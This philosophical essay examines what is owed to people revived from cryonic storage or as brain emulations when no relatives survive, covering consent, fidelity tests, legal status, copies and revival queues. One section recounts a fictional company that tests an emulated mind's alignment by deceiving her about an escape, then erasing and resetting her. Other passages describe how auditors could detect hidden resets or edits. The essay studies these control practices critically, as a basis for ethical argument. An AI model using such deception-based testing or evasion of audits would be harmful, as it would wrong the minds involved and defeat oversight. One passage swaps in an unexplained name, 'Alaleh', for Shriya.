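Many people in the archive died old and with damaged brains, so these criteria would exclude much of it. But researchers could still choose Ruth because she has no family to sue them. Merkle's principles are a better starting point. He wants researchers to test any method on animals, including primates, before using it on patients, obtain informed consent, check that as much of the personality as possible survives, and make a secure backup before any risky step.

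He also proposes a way to test a method on human beings without waking anyone from storage. Tiny robots, which nobody has built, would record every nerve impulse in a terminally ill volunteer's brain, and researchers would build an emulation from the recordings. After the volunteer's death, they would store the brain by one of the old methods, carry out the cold stages of the repair, scan the result and build a second emulation from the scan. They would compare the two emulations as data, without running the second. To test rewarming, they would warm separate samples of one cubic millimetre, which are too small to be conscious.

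Merkle rejects the more obvious experiment, reviving the volunteer, because it might create a new person who never consented. But he applies this reasoning unevenly, since he allows researchers to run emulations made from living volunteers. He suggests that if an emulation fails within seconds or minutes, they could erase it with the volunteer's prior consent. By his own argument, they would need the emulation's consent. He has a better suggestion for slower failures, which is to pause the emulation and store it until someone can restore it to health.

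Merkle also worries that people who can't afford treatment might volunteer because emulation is their only chance of survival, so he would first test the recording and emulation steps on healthy volunteers. Even after careful tests, someone will be the first person to wake from storage. That should be someone who clearly agreed in writing to an experimental revival, and whose reasons still make sense. Having no family should neither qualify nor disqualify a person from going first, but anyone without relatives needs an independent advocate with the power to stop the attempt.

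### Checking an emulation without a relative

Families aren't very reliable judges of whether a revived person is still the same. A griefbot can sound like a dead father, and his children may badly want to believe it is him. A sister might still notice that a woman has lost her sense of humour, but Ruth has no surviving relatives who could notice such a change.

Merkle would turn his comparison into a score by subtracting the percentage difference between the two emulations from 100, so identical emulations have a "revival fidelity" of 100%. This score is useful for testing a method, but it can't be calculated for Ruth because nobody recorded her brain while she was alive. It also doesn't show what has changed, and a difference of 1% could be trivial or could include every memory of her mother. Merkle notes that even the recordings may miss a synapse that only occasionally affects the brain's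 activity, so the robots might have to inject signals to find it.

Linssen and Koene recommend many tests at several levels. Some compare patterns of electrical activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they fire together. Others measure attention, language, planning, motor skill and memory. The aim is to match the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They suggest running the first tests right after the upload, before the shock of a new existence changes the person. They regard even comprehensive testing as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

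Most of these tests need results from Ruth's lifetime for comparison, so archives should start collecting such results from new clients now. A client could also write down twenty facts that nobody else knows, such as the name of a childhood toy, and seal the answers with an outside party. If the revived person gets eighteen right, much of their memory has probably survived. Rothblatt recommends that clients record their experiences in a "mindfile", so that engineers can restore whatever the brain has lost. This might help someone who has no relatives to fill the gaps, but it would spoil the test, because the emulation could have learned the answers from the file. The archive should therefore keep test material separate from the material used for repair.

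For someone like Ruth, who left no sealed answers, the custodian may have only school records, medical notes and letters. Before waking her, it can check the scan for signs of damage and rely on how well the method worked for people researchers could test. It can test her memory and personality only after waking her, when a bad result no longer entitles anyone to delete her.

### When to revive, wait or leave alone

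The custodian should revive Ruth when she has asked for it or clearly would have, the method has worked repeatedly in people whose records were in similar condition, and a decent health service would pay as much for another patient. Someone must also have agreed to support her afterwards, and an outside body must be able to enforce her right to leave. If she will run as an emulation, she also needs protection against secret copies and changes of speed. If these conditions are met, the custodian should not refuse to revive her because she has no family.

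If anything revival requires is missing but could improve, the custodian should usually wait. Suppose the method for reviving Ruth now succeeds 60% of the time and should reach 90% in ten years, while the archive has a 1% chance of losing her each year. Waiting ten years raises her overall chance from 60% to about 81%. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the success rate is growing by less than about 1% of its current value each year. Someone whose elderly wife is still alive has a reason to accept worse odds sooner, but Ruth has no such deadline. The custodian should set a date to review her case, because otherwise waiting can become neglect.

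It should never revive someone who clearly refused, or make another emulation of someone whose earlier emulation left for good and set no conditions for a return. It should also never wake anyone from a record so damaged that engineers would have to invent most of the person. Whoever woke would have Ruth's name but someone else's mind, and might spend years looking for a past that nobody could confirm.

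## What a revived or emulated person is owed

Once Ruth is awake, most doubts about her moral status disappear. If doctors have repaired her brain, she is a living woman with the same basic claims as anybody else, whether she is the Ruth who died or a new person with Ruth's memories. If she is running as an emulation, some people will doubt that she feels anything. Sandberg told Live Science that it is better to assume emulated people have feelings and rights, even if we aren't sure. Wrongly assuming this would waste some money, but wrongly denying it could mean tormenting a person.

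It is less certain that anyone will respect her claims. She has no relatives, her skills are eighty years out of date, and her most recent legal record is of her death.

### People without a state

The philosopher Hannah Arendt published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951, after years of being stateless herself. The book describes the Europeans who lost their citizenship between the world wars and whom no other country would take in. No government protected them when they had only their humanity to appeal to, although politicians had long said that nobody could lose their human rights. In a passage reproduced by the online bibliography For Work / Against Work, Arendt observes that even a slave had a place in society, while the stateless had lost a community "willing and able to guarantee any rights whatsoever". She wrote that people discovered a "right to have rights" only through such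 losses. Verso Books' *Nothing but human* quotes her explanation that having this right means living where others judge you by your actions and opinions.

Arendt also proposed testing whether people have lost their human rights by asking whether committing a small burglary would improve their legal position, since a burglar at least gets a lawyer. An emulated Ruth could easily be in that situation. If the law treats her as a company's software, the company can delete her without giving a reason, but if the police accuse her of fraud, someone has to record her name and hear her side.

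Ruth has a moral claim not to be deleted even where no court would hear her, just as Crusoe had a claim not to be shot by the sailor. Serena Parekh reads Arendt as rejecting the view that rights come from human nature and would hold even if only one person existed. That rejection is plausible for legal rights, since there is no right to a lawyer where there are no courts, but it is hard to extend to moral claims. Arendt called the situation of the stateless a calamity, and it is hard to see why it was one unless they had a claim to something better.

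According to the political theorist Judith Shklar, Arendt thought the only fundamental right was to be a legal citizen of some state. Shklar adds that this meant a legal entitlement, not membership of a people with a shared past. This is encouraging for someone without survivors, such as Ruth, because a parliament could quickly make her a citizen even though nobody can give her old community back.

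### Guardians, courts and citizenship

A guardian's main job would be to visit Ruth, inspect the records of how the operator treats her, and go to court if something is wrong. But Ruth is an adult who can speak for herself, so she needs an advocate she can dismiss. A guardian with the power to decide for her makes sense only while she is too confused to choose.

A court would have to let Ruth, or someone acting for her, sue for injuries to herself. The damages after Chatsworth were for the families' distress, and she has no family. The court would also have to act fast, because an operator who speeds her up could make a three-month wait for a hearing feel like centuries. On the first day, a judge should be able to order the operator to return her to normal speed and preserve the logs.

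Citizenship would give an emulated person a country that can't expel her and officials who have to act on her complaints. That country's laws would have to bind her operator wherever the computer running her is. Otherwise, a company could escape them by moving her file abroad.

All these protectors would hold power over her too. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares creating an emulated person to implanting a device in a child that lets one man change the child's personality, or kill the child, at the press of a button. This would be acceptable if everyone could be trusted to act justly, but in the real world it depends on what stops him from abusing the device. Chomanski doubts that regulators are much more trustworthy than operators. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest an equivalent of child protection services, because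 people could mistreat digital minds inside a computer without being seen. Chomanski doubts that the same model would work, citing several studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing.

He prefers competition. Emulated people with an income could hire protection agencies and switch if the service was bad, or choose their citizenship from states competing for their taxes. This might work for a sought-after engineer, but Ruth has no income, and her operator may control the line she would use to call an agency. Two of his other suggestions suit her better. People who expect to survive as emulations could hire an agency in advance, and an archive could include this in its storage contract. For emulated animals, he suggests letting outsiders sue over abuse and keep part of the damages. A similar rule would give strangers a reason to check on Ruth, although,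 as he admits, it would also give them a financial interest in abuse taking place.

### Pain and experiments

Much of the discussion of what emulated people need goes back to Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his rule that we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under that rule, researchers could do to an emulated Ruth only what they could do to a hospital patient.

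An operator could run a painful experiment on Ruth and then restore the state saved just before it. A hospital patient remembers being hurt and may have bruises, but Ruth would sincerely tell her next visitor that nobody had ever hurt her. An auditor could still catch this by comparing the computing time the operator used with the time Ruth remembers living. If her machine did enough computing for three months of her life and she remembers only one, somebody has probably been running her, or a copy of her, for the other two.

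Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated person may volunteer for a lethal experiment if a backup will replace her. She would lose only her memories since the last backup, which he calls a partial death. Current research ethics forbids such experiments, even on oneself. Even if they were allowed, her consent would count for little if she needed the fee to pay for her electricity.

If Ruth woke in her own body, she would face a more ordinary danger. Doctors and historians would be fascinated by her, and a clinic could present its research to her as follow-up care. She would have no relative who might question repeated blood tests.

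### Pausing, editing and speed

In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg warns that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulated person's mental states. Stopping her is even easier, and she can't feel it happen. If the operator switches her off for ten years to save electricity, her next thought follows the last one. She would notice the gap from a calendar, unless the operator controls that too, whereas a friend would have noticed within a week. BioEdge raises the possibility of a right to be run from time to time, but a custodian could satisfy that right by running her for one hour every decade. By default she should run continuously, with pauses only if she agrees or in an emergency such as a power failure.

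Sandberg has also asked whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time so that she can interact with people outside, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer*. At a tenth of normal speed, Ruth would take ten seconds to say what should take one. At 1,000 times normal speed, she would wait what felt like almost three hours for a ten-second answer. An operator could cut her off from everyone by changing her speed, even if all visitors were allowed.

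Editing an emulated person can also remove her objection to the edit. If an operator made Ruth more docile, she wouldn't mind the change. An outside auditor could compare her with a copy saved a month earlier, but a difference wouldn't prove that she had been edited, because people also change as they learn and forget. The auditor could start the copy, show it everything she had seen since, and check whether it turned out the same, but this would make someone live through her month again. Sandberg's suggestion of tamper-resistant hardware looks better, provided the machine keeps a permanent record of every change made from outside.

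### Private memories

If Ruth is emulated, her memories are data that staff might learn to search. A thief could copy her file and question the copy until it revealed her secrets. Bostrom and Shulman say such piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. If Ruth instead woke in her own body after doctors had scanned her brain to repair it, she would face a similar risk, because the scan would still exist after she went home. She should be able to keep the scan herself or have it erased.

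Ruth's privacy can conflict with her safety, since somebody has to look inside the computer to detect mistreatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access, which reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. If the inspector is a person, it would have to agree to this memory loss. For Ruth, it would usually be enough to inspect what the operator did to her, without reading her thoughts.

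### Legal identity, property and a livelihood

Sandberg expects emulations to gain legal personhood "eventually" if they behave like human beings, according to *Will killing robots be unethical* (2014). He may be right, but personhood granted later would do little to help the first people to wake.

The law can fail even someone who is undoubtedly human. Donald Miller disappeared from Ohio in the 1980s, and a court declared him dead in 1994. He appeared in court in 2013 to ask for the ruling to be cancelled, but the judge refused because state law allowed such changes only within three years. Ruth would be applying eighty years late, and if her operator never registered her, nobody would report her missing.

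A state could register whoever wakes from Ruth's record as a legal person from that day, without deciding whether she is the Ruth who died. She could then open a bank account and sue. Her right to Ruth's savings might still depend on her being Ruth, so people who sign up for storage should leave their money to "whoever wakes from my record".

Sandberg also proposes that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. They would still need money for electricity, and an emulated person who can't pay for computing stops running. Income support is therefore at least as urgent for emulated people as for refugees, and both groups would need training and language lessons before they could earn much.

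Debt is another danger. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a piece of fiction, sets out the terms on which an uploaded man will cooperate with whoever runs him. He rules out torture, insists on contact with outsiders, and accepts a debt for being run only if he has a reasonable chance of paying it off or will be freed. If Ruth's revival cost $28 million and the archive billed her for it, she could work for centuries without clearing the debt. She never agreed to that price and could not decline it, so she should owe nothing beyond what she had set aside. Her advocate should also see the accounts, since an operator could keep her in debt by overcharging her for electricity.

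### Hanson's economy of emulations

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to forecast a society in which emulations do almost all the work. He expects employers to make enormous numbers of copies of a few very productive people. Whenever wages rise above the cost of running a copy, someone will make another, so competition pushes wages down to about that cost. In his forecast, most emulations work most of the time, and many exist for a single task and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks they would see the end of a short-lived copy as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying. Carl Shulman predicts that emulated labour would replace biological human workers and drive down their wages, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

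Ruth probably wouldn't be among the people worth copying. Suppose any emulation costs $10 an hour to run, and the best workers do in one hour what takes her two. If they work for $10 an hour, nobody will pay her more than $5 an hour, half of what it costs to run her. Slowing her down wouldn't help, because her output would fall along with her costs. In Hanson's economy she is more likely to stop running for lack of money than to be worked to exhaustion, so she would need support that didn't depend on a wage.

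Those who do find work appear to be exploited, because they must accept whatever keeps them running. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness could still approve if most of these lives were even slightly good, since there would be so many of them. A libertarian might have no objection if every worker had agreed. A Kantian would object to creating people merely as a means to profit. A republican, who thinks freedom means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, would object even if the employers were kind. Ending a short-lived copy is killing if the copy is a separate person, but if the person survives in the other copies, the loss is closer to amnesia.

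### Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma in 2080. The company combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so Emma is a new person and has no family. The paper is about alignment, or making an artificial mind's goals fit human values, and much of what the company does to Emma is safety testing. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind.

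The company also resets Emma to get more work out of her. She performs worse as she ages, and running her while she sleeps costs money, so the engineers keep returning her to earlier states. They find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

Each of these working days could be pleasant, but her life never progresses. She can't keep a friend or get tired enough of the job to leave it, and her belief about the holiday is part of the company's method. If the company reset her every evening for ten years, she would have about 3,650 first days back at work, and on each one she would remember none of the others.

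If a life goes well only to the extent that it feels good, it is hard to say what resetting Emma takes from her, apart from more good days. Theories that also value friendship, achievement or knowing the truth about one's situation can explain the harm better. Bradley and Saad reject the simple utilitarian view that the company wrongs her only if it causes her more suffering than happiness. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. They also think the company must justify its treatment of Emma even if it isn't sure she is conscious, because a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human being's is enough to require a justification.

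A desire theorist would ask what Emma wants, but the company has shaped her desires. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it can be permissible to create artificial people who want above all to serve. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma doesn't start out that way. The company has to manipulate her before she will agree, and it can't get her informed consent to a process that relies on deceiving her. Petersen's defence would be even weaker for Ruth, because she had a lifetime of her own values before anyone ran her, and an operator who edited her until she loved filing would destroy those values.

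If an inspector asked Emma how she was, she would say that she felt rested and had just been on holiday. If the inspector came back a week later, they would quickly discover the truth, because Emma wouldn't recognise them.

### Company

Friends would therefore make Ruth safer as well as happier. But letting her have friends is a different duty from supplying them.

The duty to permit companionship is strict. Anyone who controls Ruth's access to other people has to let her talk to them privately and at a speed both sides can follow. This is a small burden, and Ruth is an innocent adult whom nobody has a right to isolate.

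A duty to provide companionship is harder to assign. No individual has to be Ruth's friend, and someone who visited her only out of duty would not really be a friend. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argued in 2013 for a human right against social deprivation, including a right to minimally adequate access to decent human contact. Society could honour this right with regular visitors, shared housing and introductions to others from Ruth's time. She would be free to refuse all of it, since some people who outlive their families like being alone.

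If an operator runs an emulated person in a virtual world she can't leave, allowing visitors isn't enough, because nobody has heard of her and so nobody will ask to visit. The operator must either let her out or bring people to her. A prison likewise can't defend solitary confinement by saying that the prisoner may receive friends.

An operator might instead create a companion for Ruth. A chatbot that imitated her sister would deceive her unless she knew what it was. Creating a new person designed to like her would relieve her loneliness, but it would put that person in a position rather like Emma's.

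### What the reviver owes

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing among the questions people must answer before the technology matures. The obvious candidate for that responsibility is whoever chose to run the emulation.

If Ruth was dormant, her reviver resembles someone who pulls a stranger out of a river. The rescuer should get the stranger to the bank and call an ambulance, but doesn't have to house her for life. If the emulation is a new person, the reviver resembles a parent, who owes far more because they chose to bring a helpless person into the world. Bostrom and Shulman assign obligations both to an AI's original developer and to whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist. By the same reasoning, a company that ran somebody else's scan couldn't pass all responsibility back to the people who made it.

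The reviver could object that he didn't cause the deaths of Ruth's family, so he isn't responsible for her being poor and alone. The philosopher Harry Silverstein described a comparable case in 1987. A doctor saves a dying patient with the only available drug, knowing that it will damage the patient's kidneys years later. The doctor doesn't seem to owe the patient a kidney just for having saved the patient's life. This is a fairly good argument against an unlimited obligation. But the doctor had to act at once. Ruth could have stayed in storage until someone had arranged a home and an income for her, so a reviver who didn't wait is responsible for her waking without them.

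The reviver therefore owes Ruth more than other people do, at least until she can manage on her own or public support takes over. If the method of revival damaged her, this obligation could last for the rest of her life. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry about large numbers of emulated "patients" whom nobody is allowed to switch off or realistically able to cure. Making revivers pay for that care would give them a good reason not to start reviving people too early.

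Parents also have authority over their children, which a reviver shouldn't claim. Ruth was an adult before anyone on the staff was born, and she can refuse advice, move to another operator or leave for good. Her support shouldn't depend on the reviver staying in business, so the money should be in a separate fund before she wakes. If the fund runs out anyway, she is like Goodin's patient whom a clerical error left off every doctor's list, and the rest of society has to take over her support.

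## Copies, and archives of thousands

A custodian can copy a file in minutes, so it may one day have to care for two Ruths, or ten thousand. What it owes them depends on whether each copy is a backup that nobody has run, is running in exact step with another copy, or has had experiences of its own.

### Backups that nobody has run

Suppose Ruth is awake as an emulation and the archive also keeps a saved copy of her. If someone erases the saved copy, she carries on uninterrupted, and it would be strange to say that anyone had died. But in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that a villain who deletes a person's backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup and nobody notices. He leaves open how serious the wrong is, and whether it resembles assault or ordinary reckless endangerment.

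The risk of deleting a copy depends on how many others exist. If each archive has a 1% chance of failing every year, going from two backups to one cuts the chance that Ruth still has one after a century from 60% to 37%. Erasing one of two backups is therefore serious, while erasing one of 10,000, spread over many archives, would hardly affect her. The custodian owes its duty to Ruth, not to the individual files, so it can delete surplus copies if it needs the disk space, provided enough remain and it hasn't promised to keep them all.

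The same is true if Ruth is dormant and all her copies are in storage. Only deleting the last usable copy would end her chance of waking.

### Two emulations in exact step

Two computers could also run the same emulation of Ruth in identical virtual rooms, so that whatever happens on one machine happens on the other. An operator might do this so that the second machine could take over if the first broke down. It isn't obvious whether this would produce one stream of experience or two.

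In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. He argues against the opposing view, Unification, on which there is only one experience, mainly by drawing out its consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so the pain would be no reason against making the copy. The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological data suggest. Every possible state of a human brain then almost certainly exists somewhere already, so nobody on Earth could cause any new pain or pleasure. A person's brain might also suddenly stop producing experience because some distant brain had already been through the same states.

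Unification would also make it hard to learn anything from observation. We trust a measurement because most people who get that reading are right. In an infinite universe, faulty instruments somewhere produce every wrong reading. If each possible experience occurred only once, as Unification holds, misled observers would be no rarer than correct ones.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons exchanging one small part at a time until all the matter had changed places. If you were one of these brains, you would end up on the other side without crossing the table at any step, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whether or not we say that the brains changed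 places.

One could object that Bostrom infers a fact about experience from the ethical conclusions he wants. But his case doesn't rest on ethics alone, and it is very hard to believe that torturing someone does less harm because a brain in the same state exists in another galaxy.

For an operator, it matters where the second stream begins. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer lengthwise, one wire at a time. If engineers double each small component but rejoin the signals straight afterwards, the machine still has one stream. It has two once the halves are insulated from each other, so that each would carry on by itself if it received different input. Error-correcting hardware therefore wouldn't give Ruth a double, but a live mirror on another machine would, and any migraine she had would then occur twice. Bostrom thinks some intermediate machines would produce a fraction of a stream, such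 as 0.85, although it would feel no different from a whole one.

Suppose the operator now switches off the mirror. Two streams of experience don't prove that there are two people, and Bostrom sets personal identity aside. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If there is one Ruth in two places, she loses only a duplicate of her current experience. If there are two women, one of them has died, although all her memories and plans continue on the other machine. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about survival will think she has lost very little, but that won't console people who disagree with him.

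The operator can't resolve this by asking them. If he asks both the same question, they will give the same answer, and even if both agree, he still has to choose one. If he asks only one, they are no longer identical. He should ask Ruth before he starts a mirror. Not starting one would be better still, because a backup saved every few minutes protects her almost as well and doesn't create another person who might be killed.

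### Copies that have lived apart

Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with a humanlike mind who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup that is five months old. To her, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. This seems closer to amnesia than to death. But if the backup had been ten years old, much more would have been lost, and if it dated from when Shriya was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel asks whether death might then be a matter of degree.

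That may be a good way to measure what Alaleh has lost, but it is less suitable for deciding whether an operator may delete one of two copies who are both awake. Suppose two Ruths began to run separately this morning. If the operator deletes one tonight, the survivor lacks only a day of her memories. But the Ruth facing deletion has plans for tomorrow, and she can say that she doesn't want to die. An operator who counted only lost memories would have to treat her objection as trivial because she had run separately for only a day.

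Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to take such deaths more seriously. They suggest that dying young may be a great deprivation for someone who could have lived a long time. Firms could erase an outdated digital mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, which might lead to vast numbers of very short lives. A copy erased after a day would have died young, even if it remembered eighty years of life.

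The safest rule is that once a copy has run separately, nobody may delete it without its consent. If the operator runs out of hardware, it can pause one copy of Ruth and store her, which would make her wait but wouldn't end her life.

### Promises, property and family

Questions about a backup's promises and property arise only when someone runs it. Schwitzgebel supposes that the restored Shriya keeps the original's possessions, so nobody else inherits them after the accident. He is less sure about promises made after the backup. If the original promised in July to give lectures in China, he thinks a Shriya restored from a five-month-old backup should perhaps give them, but perhaps not if the backup is five years old. A Shriya restored from a childhood backup presumably wouldn't have to.

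Shriya could also deny responsibility for a crime committed in July. If someone had installed her in a second body in March, and she had lived separately since then, nobody would blame her for what the other Shriya did. The only difference in the actual case is that the installation came later. This argument is fairly strong, but it also implies that the July salary wasn't hers, so she would need some other reason to keep the money.

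Two copies who are awake at once remember the same past but go on to live separate lives. Suppose Ruth borrowed $1,000 from a friend before anyone copied her. Both Ruths remember the loan, and either can repay it, but the friend is owed only $1,000 in total. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of a digital mind may share rights and responsibilities, including intellectual property and reputation, much as we hold people responsible for what they did when they were younger. A promise made after the copying binds only the Ruth who made it, and each Ruth keeps what she earns.

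Savings don't double either. If Ruth left $200,000 to "whoever wakes from my record" and two women woke from it, an equal split would give each of them $100,000. Anyone who writes such a will should say how many copies they are willing to have and how the copies should share the money. If a company copies Ruth without asking, she loses half of her savings and has to compete with the second Ruth for her job. The second Ruth has done nothing wrong, so the company should pay for her.

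Family ties are harder to divide. If Ruth had a granddaughter, both copies would remember teaching the girl to swim, and neither would have a better claim to have done it. The granddaughter could love both. But a husband who promised to live with one woman hasn't promised to live with two, and if he chooses one, the other loses her marriage through no fault of her own. Anyone with a living family therefore has a strong reason to refuse copying. A person without survivors lacks that reason, and a careless custodian might see her as easier to copy.

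### Whether copies are company for each other

If one copy of Ruth is awake, the copy in storage may no longer count as a person without survivors.

Stored copies that aren't running can't keep each other company. Two emulations running in exact step would do little better, since they would say the same things at the same moment. But two copies of Ruth who had lived apart for a year could have a real conversation. They would be the only people alive who remembered her sister, which would give them the shared past that Margalit thought close relationships need. If they also thought of themselves as a "we" and cared about each other's good, their relationship would be communal in Metz's sense.

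The Ruth who is awake could also protect the one in storage. She would know what "Revive me only if I can be independent" was supposed to mean, and she might notice if engineers had changed the other's personality.

The two Ruths would be a rather fragile community, though, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge and may compete for the same savings. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could experiment on one copy to find its psychological weaknesses, then use them against all the others. An operator who had learned how to talk one Ruth out of complaining could do the same with the other, who is her only witness, so she would still need an advocate who isn't a copy of her.

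No one should copy Ruth just to give her company. The copy would be as lonely as Ruth, and would also have to learn that someone had created her to be a companion. She might remember agreeing to be copied, but she may have agreed expecting to be the one who kept her home.

### Estimates of the number of digital minds

If copying is this easy, emulated people could soon outnumber everyone in the archive. No forecast focuses on emulated people, but two recent studies of digital minds in general show how hard it is to count them.

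Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers four things one might count: distinct individuals, the amount of computation, the welfare at stake and the effect on society. Individuals are hard to count when software can be cloned or split into several versions, so he mostly counts by role, meaning a system's relationship with its users. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred minds. He leaves out minds that are created but never really used.

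Counting by use, he gets a median estimate of about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 253 million in 2035, with upper estimates of 2.3 billion and 20 billion. His definition relies on outward traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and he doesn't claim these systems would be conscious. He expects most of them to be things like virtual friends, secretaries and game characters. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how many emulated people there will be. He names Robin Hanson's economy of emulations as one possible future, and regards the share of work done by personlike systems as a major uncertainty.

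His method suits a forecast of social change, but an archive couldn't use it. Ruth has no role while she is in storage, so the count would leave her out. If she woke and took two jobs, it might include her twice. Measuring computation would also give zero for Ruth in storage, and it would count her as a thousand people if she ran at 1,000 times normal speed.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how long after the creation of the first digital mind it would take for digital minds to match the total welfare capacity (how much a being can benefit or suffer) of various numbers of people. The median answers were one year for 1,000 people, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, so the averages were far higher, at almost 500 years for a trillion. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample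 probably contains too many people who think digital minds are important.

The experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so these figures aren't forecasts about emulations either. They gave a median probability of 88% that a brain simulation could in principle have experiences, but only 15% that one would be the first digital mind. Several of their reasons for expecting rapid growth would apply to emulations too, especially the ease of copying. One comment was that brain simulations may face more barriers to growth than machine-learning systems.

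Some respondents questioned whether anyone could calculate the sum. One asked where to draw the boundary of an individual mind, and thought that current language models might have small amounts of experience scattered over many brief moments. An emulation of one brain is an easier case, because it begins with one person's memories and an archive can record each copy made. Even so, the custodian can't work out from total welfare capacity how many people are stored.

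### A queue of 100 years

Suppose all 10,000 people in the archive can be revived, but the custodian can revive only 100 a year. The last person will wake in the hundredth year. If a lottery decides the order, each person's expected wait is 50.5 years, counting revival in the first year as a one-year wait.

If the 400 people with relatives go first, they wake during the first four years, after an average wait of 2.5 years. The other 9,600 wait an average of 52.5 years. Priority shortens the average wait by 48 years for the 400 and lengthens it by two years for the others. The total wait stays the same, since 400 × 48 and 9,600 × 2 both equal 19,200 years.

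Waiting two years is risky, even for people who feel nothing in the meantime, because their records could be lost. Suppose each record has an independent 1% chance of being lost every year. The queue then runs out after about 70 years, with roughly 6,950 people woken and 3,050 records lost. Under a lottery, about 278 of the 400 wake. If the 400 go first, about 394 of them wake, but 116 fewer people without survivors ever do. This lowers each of those people's chances by only about one percentage point, but 116 people is still a lot.

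The rule becomes much harsher when new records keep arriving. In the following figures, nobody's record is lost, and newcomers with relatives also go ahead of the 9,600 but behind the original 400:

| Rule | Average wait for the 400 | Average wait for the 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no newcomers | 50.5 years | 50.5 years |
| Relatives first, no newcomers | 2.5 years | 52.5 years |
| Relatives first, 50 newcomers with relatives a year | 2.5 years | About 104 years |
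| Relatives first, 100 newcomers with relatives a year | 2.5 years | They never wake |

In the last case, the newcomers take every place that becomes free. The custodian decides every year that somebody with a waiting family should go before Ruth, without ever deciding to abandon her.

A lottery can also keep some people in storage longer than necessary if the custodian repeats it every year and includes newcomers. If 10,000 people are waiting, and 100 arrive and 100 are revived each year, each person has a 1% chance of revival a year. About 37% of the original group would still be in storage after a century. It is better to draw the order once and put newcomers at the back, so that everyone in the original group wakes within 100 years.

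Extra capacity would help more than any change in the order. If the archive could revive 200 people a year, the average wait would fall to 25.5 years. Bostrom and Shulman think that if advanced AI makes humanity very rich, past generations should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's share. They mention carrying out dead people's wishes as one way to benefit them. Some of that money could pay for a shorter queue for people in storage who wanted to wake.

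### Who should go first

The usual case for putting people with relatives first is that more people benefit. A revived grandfather gets his life back, and his granddaughter gets her grandfather back. Shulman and Bostrom consider a more general principle, that we may favour beings who are more closely integrated into our communities. Most states seem to rely on something like it when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would also favour digital assistants and factory workers over human strangers. In the archive, it would put Ruth behind anyone with more social ties, including a week-old office program. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppression.

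There is a better argument for giving some of the 400 priority. Unlike Ruth, a man whose wife is still alive has a deadline, and years with his wife would benefit him as well as her. The argument applies to people who would return to someone they knew, but not to those whose only relative is a great-grandniece they never met. It also doesn't justify unlimited priority. If the custodian reserved 20 places a year for such reunions and gave the other 80 to the 9,600 people without survivors, it would wake them all within 120 years, however many newcomers arrived.

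Paying for revival is acceptable if it creates new places. If twenty rich clients pay for twenty extra revivals, nobody else waits longer. But if they buy twenty of the hundred existing places, they push twenty other people back in the queue, and those who could never pay might wait forever. A client who paid in advance has a claim based on the archive's promise, but the archive shouldn't have sold more places than it could provide.

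Order of arrival is simple and hard to manipulate, and it guarantees that newcomers never displace Ruth. It also rewards the people who took the greatest gamble. But the date someone entered storage depends mostly on when they were born and fell ill. The earliest records also tend to be in the worst condition, so many cryonicists expect the last people stored to be the first revived. If revival is possible only for recent records at first, the custodian can start with those, but it should let people with older records keep their place when a suitable method arrives.

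Hospitals often treat the neediest patients first. Nobody in storage is in pain, so the closest equivalent to need is the danger of being lost. A woman whose only record is in a failing container should go before a man with five good backups, unless the custodian can move her to a better container. Schwitzgebel considers a similar choice, in which firefighters can save either two ordinary human beings or two AI persons who have backups from seven months ago. He thinks they should probably save the human beings, but he worries that AI persons won't have fully equal rights if irreplaceable people always come first. This is a reason to limit such priority to emergencies.

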